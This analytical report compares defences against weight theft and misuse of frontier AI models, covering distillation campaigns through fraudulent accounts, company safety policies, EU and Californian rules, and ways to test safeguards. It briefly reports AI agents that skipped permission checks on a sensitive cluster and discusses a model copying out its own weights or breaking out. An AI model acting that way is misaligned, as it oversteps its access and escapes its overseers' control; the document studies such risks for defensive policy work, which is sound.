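In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

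The distillation requests could also look ordinary. Anthropic gives an example, which a bank might also send, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. Anthropic says the purpose became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Even that pattern can be hard to see, because the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

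Egress limits hardly help here. If 16 million answers were each 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 72 gigabytes, a small fraction of a 2-terabyte weights file. More importantly, all of that text would leave as answers to customers' requests, which a hosted service is meant to send.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. They accuse the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

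According to the agencies, the companies send requests through the model developers' own APIs, cloud providers and services that combine many models behind one interface. They also use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route stops working, their software switches to another. The companies check the quality of the answers for signs that a model developer has started to interfere with them.

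The agencies recommend three actions:

- detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and usage, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance
- subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, so that they are less useful
- sharing information among developers, cloud platforms and other API providers, since each sees only part of a campaign.

The second recommendation is risky because developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A customer whose request is blocked can complain or go elsewhere, but a legitimate data analyst who gets subtly worse answers may rely on them without knowing they are worse.

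Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several US models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models was available. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of this, but not how DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 by mid-2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's evidence partly supports, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

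### The reply that distillation is a standard technique

Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July 2026. They are right about the technique itself, which the three US agencies call legitimate and useful and Anthropic calls widely used.

The dispute is about permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms restrict customers from using Claude's answers to build a competitor. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around those rules is deceptive, whatever one thinks of the rules. But distillers can get what they want by sending requests and saving the answers. That is different from breaking into a computer network, which is how Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI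 technology* (2026) describes what the White House had found.

People also disagree about how much distillers gain. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the amount of data is a crude measure of that gain. A stronger model's answers sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and learning to use them well is itself a research problem.

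Anthropic's figures are a reason for some caution about crediting a model's ability to distillation. The company attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the total. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other developers, or its exchanges may have been unusually valuable, so nobody can tell from these counts how much of a model's ability came from distillation. According to the Washington Examiner, the White House memo also acknowledges that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of the US models.

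### How distillation affects safety

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because companies have released distilled models with weaker safeguards than their abilities call for. It gives the example of Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), which it says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible because a distiller chooses the training data and can leave out the refusals.

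Safeguards limit what a distiller can collect. If a classifier blocks every request to build an exploit, the distiller gets no exploits to train on. An account without that classifier would be a much better source of that data, which gives a developer another reason to vet the customers of its less restricted models.

### Anthropic's defences against distillation

According to the security blogger's summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts an attempt to train on Claude's answers as a successful attack only if it meets two conditions. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, and training on them must really improve a model at tasks Anthropic considers high-risk, which are coding, cyberattacks and biology. This definition is sensible because it considers what the attacker gains as well as how much data leaves.

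The defences hide some of the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model because it shows how to reach an answer. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default given customers a summary of that reasoning instead of the full text.

With Fable 5, Anthropic extended this to the short passages that an agent writes between actions. For example, a coding agent might write that a test fails because a date is formatted wrongly, and that it will check another file next. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrites each passage of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. The user can still follow what the agent is doing, but a distiller gets less of the original reasoning.

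To measure the effect, Anthropic trained base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) on transcripts from real use and tested how much they improved. With the defences in place, the gains were clearly smaller in agentic coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. This is a better test than counting banned accounts because it measures the improvement a distiller wants. It doesn't cover every use of the answers, though. DeepSeek also had Claude grade other answers against a set of criteria so the grades could guide its own model's training. Summarising Claude's reasoning does little to stop that, because DeepSeek needed the grade itself.

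In August, Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, and the newer measures covered only Fable 5. By October, it reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range for the drop in reasoning tokens.

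*Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Anthropic put the false alarm rate of its new anti-distillation system below 0.1 per cent and considered the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping with biological weapons.

That is a large improvement in two months, but it may not be enough. A 99 per cent cut to the 16 million exchanges from February would leave 160,000, which is 16 times the number of transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. (The comparison is rough, because an exchange and a transcript may not be the same size.) Anthropic can also count only what it detects, so the figures may miss distillers who have learned to look like ordinary customers. And as the blogger points out in the summary,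 closing the legitimate routes to a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive.

### Three more cases on the border

**A customer fine-tunes a hosted model.** The customer sends examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. The developer still holds the weights, so this doesn't expose them. But fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which small, seemingly harmless changes had this effect and standard tests often failed to detect it.

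This makes fine-tuning a safe-use problem, but one that is much easier to manage than a theft. The developer can test the new version before the customer uses it, keep the classifiers running and delete the version if something goes wrong. It should treat each version as a new model for safety purposes, because test results for the original may no longer apply. Each version also gives the developer another copy to protect from theft.

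**Another company hosts the model.** When a cloud provider runs a model under contract, it has an authorised copy of the weights, but both objectives then depend partly on a company the developer doesn't control. To keep the weights confidential, the developer needs to know who at the provider can read the machines' memory. To keep use safe, it needs to know whether the same classifiers run there, who keeps the logs and who can close an account.

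Distillers already take advantage of this division. Anthropic found fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies could see a whole campaign alone. If the model runs on a customer's own machines, the customer may be able to switch off the classifiers. Confidential computing could keep the weights secret in that case, but the developer would have to put the classifiers inside the protected program too. Otherwise the customer could use the model without the classifiers, even if the weights stayed secret.

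**An employee runs the model without safeguards but copies nothing.** This doesn't breach weight confidentiality, and it isn't necessarily misuse, since employees often have good reasons to switch safeguards off, but one of them might have a bad reason. In one large example, the biological classifiers were off for eleven months on the platforms used by Anthropic's contractors. During that time, roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the companies they worked for, had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

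Anthropic later searched its remaining transcripts. Excluding authorised attempts to break the safeguards, it flagged 62 and found no concerning misuse in them. It also argued that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. That is probably true, but the contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, so many of them had enough access to get such help. The search is better evidence than this argument that nothing went wrong, although it couldn't cover transcripts Anthropic hadn't kept.

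An insider programme that checks only for attempts to copy weights would not have detected any of this. A developer also needs to know which staff can use a model without safeguards and what they do with it.

### Controls that help one objective, both, or one at the other's expense

| Control | Effect on weight confidentiality | Effect on safe use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down copying | Almost none | One objective |
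| Two-person approval to read weights | Makes theft harder for a lone insider | Almost none | One objective |
| Trained refusals | Almost none | Stop many undisguised requests | One objective |
| Blocking classifiers | Deny attackers some hacking help | Stop many harmful requests and answers | Mostly one objective |
| Secure logins | Make it harder to steal an employee's access | Make it harder to steal a trusted customer's access | Both |
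| Staff vetting | Reduces the risk of insider theft | Reduces the risk of misuse by staff with unfiltered access | Both |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Can reveal an agent that reaches the weights | Can reveal harmful actions | Both |
| Linking related accounts | Can reveal extraction | Can reveal misuse spread over several accounts | Both |
| Unfiltered access for safety testers | Creates more access to protect | Shows what the model can do and what the safeguards miss | Conflict |
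| Very few people with access to model internals | Leaves fewer people to bribe or hack | Leaves fewer researchers to find dangerous behaviour | Conflict |
| Running classifiers at every outside host | Gives more systems a connection to the model | Closes gaps between routes | Possible conflict |
| Long-term traffic logs | Help investigators, but may contain secrets that help an intruder | Reveal slow misuse | Mostly both |

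The controls in the "both" rows are a good starting point for a developer with little money, but each has to cover both groups of people. Staff vetting is one such control, and Gekker and colleagues include vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among their priorities. A company that vets only the engineers who can read the weights would miss a contractor who can use an unfiltered model but can't access the weights.

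Safety testing creates the clearest conflict. Testers need to see what a model does without its classifiers, because a classifier can hide a dangerous ability that a thief could use. The weight-security team wants as few people as possible to have access to the weights. In Nevo's example, where each person is 98 per cent reliable, giving ten testers access to a file that 20 people can already read raises the chance of a leak from 33 to 45 per cent.

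Most testers don't need the weights, however, because they can send requests to the unfiltered model through an account on the developer's servers. A tester who wants to know how easily a thief could remove the model's refusals can submit training data to a service that trains a copy and returns only that copy's answers. Researchers who study the model's internal activity need more access, but they can often work through a narrow interface.

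This arrangement moves some of the risk from the weights to the testers' accounts, so those accounts need short expiry dates, hardware security keys and close monitoring. The developer should also keep complete logs of what the testers do. An automated monitor will flag their work as misuse, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing those alarms could miss an intruder using the same account.

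## How company policies and laws set a requirement for each objective

To judge whether its controls are enough, a developer needs a requirement written down before anyone knows the result. By late 2026, the main company policies, an EU code, a Californian law and a NIST guide all dealt with both weight theft and harmful use. Most were fairly precise about one and used a vague word like "appropriate" for the other.

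### What a requirement has to settle

A requirement is testable only if it specifies five things: the model ability that triggers it, the attacker or misuser it should stop, the outcome the developer promises, the proof the developer must give, and what happens if the proof fails. The table gives an invented example for a model that might help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The thieves in the example are roughly those RAND expects an SL3 system to stop.

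| | Weight confidentiality | Safe use |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training starts on a model that the developer expects to reach this ability | Anyone, including staff, gets access to a model that may have this ability |
| **Whom to stop** | Ten professional criminals with $1 million, or one employee with sensitive access | One science graduate with a few thousand dollars and six months |
| **Outcome** | They will probably fail to copy the weights | This person will probably fail to get working help with a weapon |
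| **Proof** | An outside team with an employee's login tries to remove a dummy file | Outside testers search for a universal jailbreak for an agreed number of hours, and biologists check the answers |
| **If the proof fails** | Training stops, and the developer takes existing copies offline | The developer blocks biology requests or delays the launch until a new test succeeds |

The requirement to protect the weights has to take effect earlier than the requirement for safe use, because a thief can copy a checkpoint months before any customer uses the model. Delaying a launch stops customers from misusing the model, but it doesn't stop theft of the weights, which are already on the developer's servers.

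The easiest way to judge someone else's requirement is often to check which parts are missing. "We will apply strong security to dangerous models" has a vague trigger but doesn't specify an attacker, proof or consequence, so nobody could show that the developer had broken it.

### Anthropic's two standards

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Until early 2026, the policy required a model that passed a capability threshold to have the protections of a matching AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic divided these protections into Deployment Standards and Security Standards, which correspond closely to safe use and weight confidentiality. Anthropic activated both ASL-3 standards in May 2025, mainly because of the risk that a model could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons.

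Having two standards let Anthropic change one without the other. In October 2024, for example, it stopped requiring protection against distillation in the ASL-2 Security Standard, on the grounds that models at that level had not reached harmful capability thresholds.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why version 2.2, from May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard. The weapons scenario that worried Anthropic involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal the weights, so Anthropic concluded that they didn't significantly affect the risk.

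This argument works if a dishonest employee sells the weights to one buyer who keeps them private. It is weaker if the employee posts them online, because one leak would give everyone an unguarded model. A small number of people can also pose a large risk together, as in Nevo's example of 50 employees.

Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate protections in time.

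### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on 2 December.

The biggest change was to separate what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that one company alone might be unable to achieve the protections for more capable models, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

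Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, an approach it had found too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make, and it now covers both objectives in one sentence. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

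Joining the objectives helps because a developer can't make this argument by blocking jailbreaks while leaving the weights exposed. But a strong case on one objective can distract from a weak case on the other. Anthropic's plan for this threshold is fairly specific about use. The company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for trusted users, bug bounties (rewards for people who find jailbreaks) and other testing. On theft, it promises only "a number of noteworthy security controls", and the advice to the industry mentions precautions against "opportunistic" thieves.

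The next threshold concerns *novel* weapons that could be at least as destructive as COVID-19. In the policy's column for the industry, Anthropic says that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, which would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In the column for itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It has not committed to SL4 there, though someone who searches the policy for "SL4" could easily quote it as a commitment.

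The strictest wording applies to models that automate AI research. Models meet this threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. A developer should then be able to argue that no users, even those backed by "top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should be able to argue the same about malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive.

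To protect against theft, Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4. That seems too low for the outcome Anthropic describes, because a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top-priority target for the leading cyber powers, and SL5 is the level meant for such attacks.

This threshold already applies. In an investor filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document from the previous day says Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Both can be true because the filing is about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier document is about a single model.

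Anthropic's plan at this level includes ambitious research projects on security, central logs of all critical AI development, and internal testing that finds jailbreaks better than its bug bounties do. These measures are useful, but they do not establish that a state would fail to copy the weights.

### The proof that version 3 asks for

Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a risk report that must describe its protections and how well they work. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewer sees a version with almost nothing removed and may publish disagreements.

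One such review is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review shows that an outsider with access can contradict the company on an important point. However, it covers automated research, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its weights.

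Anthropic also sets itself public goals, and these show the same imbalance as its plans. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a safe-use goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks in the chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as everyone in the bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and marked the goal as completed on 6 October. An early security goal was to launch research projects on unprecedented levels of security, which Anthropic had done by April. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones, which was sensible because launching a project does not in itself make a company more secure.

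### Why weight security is on a list of weapons safeguards

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarises its protections against the misuse of models to make known chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, fixes for jailbreaks, vetting of users and "controls to prevent theft of model weights". A stolen copy has no classifiers, so protecting the weights closes off one way to get help with a weapon.

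This part of the policy therefore calls for weight confidentiality in order to prevent anyone from getting the model's help in causing a catastrophe. Which thieves a developer needs to guard against then depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. If the concern is misuse by beginners, an intelligence service that steals the weights and keeps them to itself adds little to the danger, so the developer could reasonably leave such services out of its security requirement. The same theft might matter enormously for other reasons, such as what the service's own government could do with the model. A requirement based only on beginners and known weapons would not cover those reasons.

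Weight security can serve other purposes too. Anthropic's August report includes it among the measures against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. The attacker is then the model itself, which already operates inside the company's systems, and the controls have to stop it from copying its own weights out. A developer with several reasons to protect its weights should identify the attacker for each and meet the strictest of the resulting requirements.

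If protecting a model's weights is only a means of restricting access to its abilities, it no longer serves that purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model. The developer may still want to protect the weights for commercial reasons, but a safety policy doesn't have to require it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes the key passages of both companies' policies. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, for instance by giving beginners meaningful help with a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

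OpenAI sets different deadlines for the two objectives. A High model needs "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment, but it needs "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI is still developing it. This timing is right because the weights can be stolen before launch. The safeguards must at least "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but in this passage OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the security controls must stop or what outcome they must achieve. Critical models need safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them.

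On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks largely on its own. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had set out work on securing its research environments, monitoring models' reasoning and improving alignment. That work was partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which the danger was a model breaking out rather than theft by an outsider.

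OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring increased its use of computing power by about 20 per cent. A requirement that takes this much computing power needs clear wording, or somebody will eventually be tempted to interpret it in a way that takes less.

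Google DeepMind has the opposite imbalance. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind recommends weight security roughly equal to RAND's SL2 for the levels that concern weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for models that accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that fully automate it. Outsiders can look up what these security levels mean and which attackers they should stop.

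DeepMind requires a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a misuse level. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body decides whether the argument is good enough. This process is flexible, but a reader of the policy can't tell in advance how many jailbreaks would be too many.

Being specific doesn't make a requirement strict. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 is vaguer about the controls but aims to stop most criminals, for a similar weapons threshold. (Google's actual security may be much better than its recommended minimum.)

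### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and, in a separate clause, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The July 2025 Code of Practice explains how providers can comply, and its safety and security chapter has a commitment for each duty.

Signatories have to define tiers of risk based on what their models can do. The passage METR quotes says the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. This prevents a developer from defining only tiers its model has already reached, which would leave it nothing to prepare for.

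The security commitment requires each signatory to state which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include both outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. However, Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate document, so the RSP alone isn't enough to establish a breach.

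The code also exempts signatories from protecting a model under this commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is based on the reasoning about means and ends.

For harmful use, signatories need safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. They don't have to specify a misuser's budget and skill level in the same way. The code gives signatories a lot of discretion on both objectives, but it is clearer about whom weight security should stop.

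### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on making developers publish their safety and security practices. A large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds, its mitigations and how it protects its weights. The law doesn't set a level of protection for the weights, but it refers to "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers insiders and tampering as well as theft.

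SB 53 is more concrete about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer still decides which mitigations are enough.

Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would have no duty to report a theft under that heading until someone was hurt. Signatories of the EU code have to report a serious breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it. The European rule is much better suited to weight confidentiality, because the time to warn others is before anyone uses the copy.

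Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 is a better starting point than the RSP for checking its compliance with SB 53, because Anthropic uses the framework for its legal duties and calls the RSP its voluntary policy. The difference matters for safe use because the framework covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no threshold.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second draft, January 2025) is voluntary guidance with seven objectives. One is to manage the risk of model theft. The others cover misuse more generally, including how to anticipate it, measure it and respond to it after launch.

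NIST's taxonomy of attacks puts the theft of a model's parameters under privacy, while the guidance puts it under misuse. These categories don't really conflict, because the taxonomy classifies what the attacker does to the model and the guidance covers what people might do with it afterwards. A company that follows the guidance will ask who might steal its model and why, but it will need something like RAND's levels to decide how much protection is enough.

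### The texts side by side

| Text | Weight confidentiality | Safe use | More specific on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" at the lowest weapons threshold; about SL4 recommended to the industry above it | Jailbreaks must be "difficult to reliably, sustainably" use; classifiers at least as robust as the first generation | Use at the lowest threshold, weights above it |
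| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "Appropriate security controls" during development | "Robust and effective safeguards" before deployment | Use, slightly |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | About SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the ability | A safety case that an internal body accepts | Weights |
| EU code, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | A stated list of attackers, including insiders | Mitigations "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Weights |
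| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | A published description of how the developer secures its weights | Published thresholds and mitigations for a numerically defined catastrophe | Use |
| NIST's misuse guidance (second draft, January 2025) | One objective of seven | The other six objectives | Use |

A developer writing its own requirement could combine the best parts of these: OpenAI's early deadline for security, DeepMind's named grades, the EU's list of attackers, and Anthropic's demand for an argument that covers both routes to harm.

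### Which policies say when to stop

In December 2025, METR compared the published policies of 12 companies and recorded which of nine elements each contained, counting the two objectives separately. Eleven policies had commitments on weight security (the South Korean company Naver's did not), and all 12 had measures to prevent harmful use. These counts show that the industry recognises both objectives, but METR counted a commitment to "appropriate security controls" the same as a commitment to a named RAND level.

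Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six set both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting deployment. Halting deployment can meet a safe-use requirement, but a company that halts only deployment may keep training a model whose weights it can't protect from theft.

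Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR counted. Under version 3, it commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet argue that the risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections, and its own protections are worse. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

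Anthropic has gone further than that wording requires. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a new model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, and may extend the delay in January. Developers should respond this way when they miss a safe-use requirement. The model's weights still exist during the delay, so it gives the security team more time but doesn't make the weights any safer.

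The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties under the AI Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### How the policies score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

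They separate containment measures, which are security controls against theft and against a model copying itself out, from deployment measures, which are safeguards against misuse. For both, they look for an if-then pair. The "if" is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and the "then" is a measurable standard the protections must reach, such as a security level for the weights or a success rate for the classifiers. The policy should also explain why that standard keeps the risk acceptable.

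| | Median score | Score for combining the best of every policy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including containment and deployment measures | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so these scores aren't comparable to exam marks. The last column is a fairer comparison because it is based on commitments that at least one company has already made. By that measure, a typical policy has about a third of what is clearly possible.

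Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and other people might have scored some criteria differently. Anthropic's score predates version 3 of its policy, so it can't show whether the rewrite made the policy better or worse.

Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. SB 53 could make this vagueness worse because it lets California fine a company for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. A promise to stop a particular attacker by a particular date gives a regulator something to check, so a company takes much less legal risk if it promises only "appropriate" security.

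## How to judge whether each objective is met

Once a developer has written down whom it must stop, it has to show that it stops them. It can arrange tests and review records of ordinary operation. Tests cover only the attackers someone thought of, and records omit any events that no one noticed. Much of the work in judging either objective is finding out how much the tests and records miss.

### Evidence about the weights

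The easiest evidence to gather is the number of copies of the weights and the number of people and programs that can read each copy. Figures prepared for a reviewer's visit are weak evidence, so the reviewer can instead pick a random day from the past few months and ask the developer to reconstruct both numbers from its logs. A developer that can't do this probably can't do it for the current day either.

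Programs with access are harder to count than people with access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, when AI agents skipped the permission checks on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters, the company wasn't logging the AI use of the employee who had started them. Even an honest list of programs with access, made that week, would probably have omitted those agents. In August, the company's automated monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

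An attempt to steal a dummy file is stronger evidence if the developer describes the attackers. SL3 is meant to stop ten professionals working for several months, so two consultants failing in two weeks is weak evidence that a developer has met it.

A successful break-in by a small team can be more informative. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. This reflects badly on OpenAI's outer defences, since real criminals could bring more people and money. But there should be several more layers between a company's ordinary systems and its weights, and a break-in tests only the layers the intruders reach.

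Physical tests check whether someone can get into a data centre, attach a device or leave with a drive. A developer that rents its computing power needs the owner's consent for these tests. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that thieves could steal models from today's top AI data centres, and probably from the most advanced ones under construction. Edouard Harris, a co-author of the report, said that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level. If he's right, testing a finished building comes too late to fix much, so reviewers should look at the plans as well.

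In an insider test, a volunteer with an ordinary job and ordinary permissions tries to take the dummy file. This measures what a dishonest employee could do. It is much harder to measure how many employees would attempt a theft, and the developer can't show that none would, so it needs to show that a dishonest employee would fail.

Outside reviewers also have to check whether each objective is met, and they get very different amounts of access. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

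A reviewer who judges weight security only by reading the company's report could spot a bad argument in it, but would miss any copy of the weights that the company forgot to mention.

Anthropic gave one of its own models more access. The Next Web reports that the company let an instance of Mythos 5 search its internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes and included three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that the company had fully redacted an especially informative incident. This suggests how much more a reviewer can find with access to the underlying records, although a developer's own product isn't an independent reviewer.

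### Evidence about use

Attempts to defeat the safeguards are the most familiar evidence. The testers' skill matters at least as much as their number. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, concludes that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. If the institute finds none, that should therefore count for more than the same result from a larger group of less successful testers.

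The value of a test also depends on how much access the tester has. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given US and UK government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. A tester who can study a classifier directly should find its weaknesses faster than a customer could, so it is more reassuring when that tester finds none.

A reviewer also needs to know how much traffic the safeguards cover. For every route to the model, the developer should report what share of requests passes through the classifiers and what share a monitor later examines. An average across all routes would hide large differences in coverage. For example, Anthropic's monitoring checks all of one category of internal agent traffic, but only 0.02 per cent of the traffic that fits none of its main categories.

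The monitor itself needs testing. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August.

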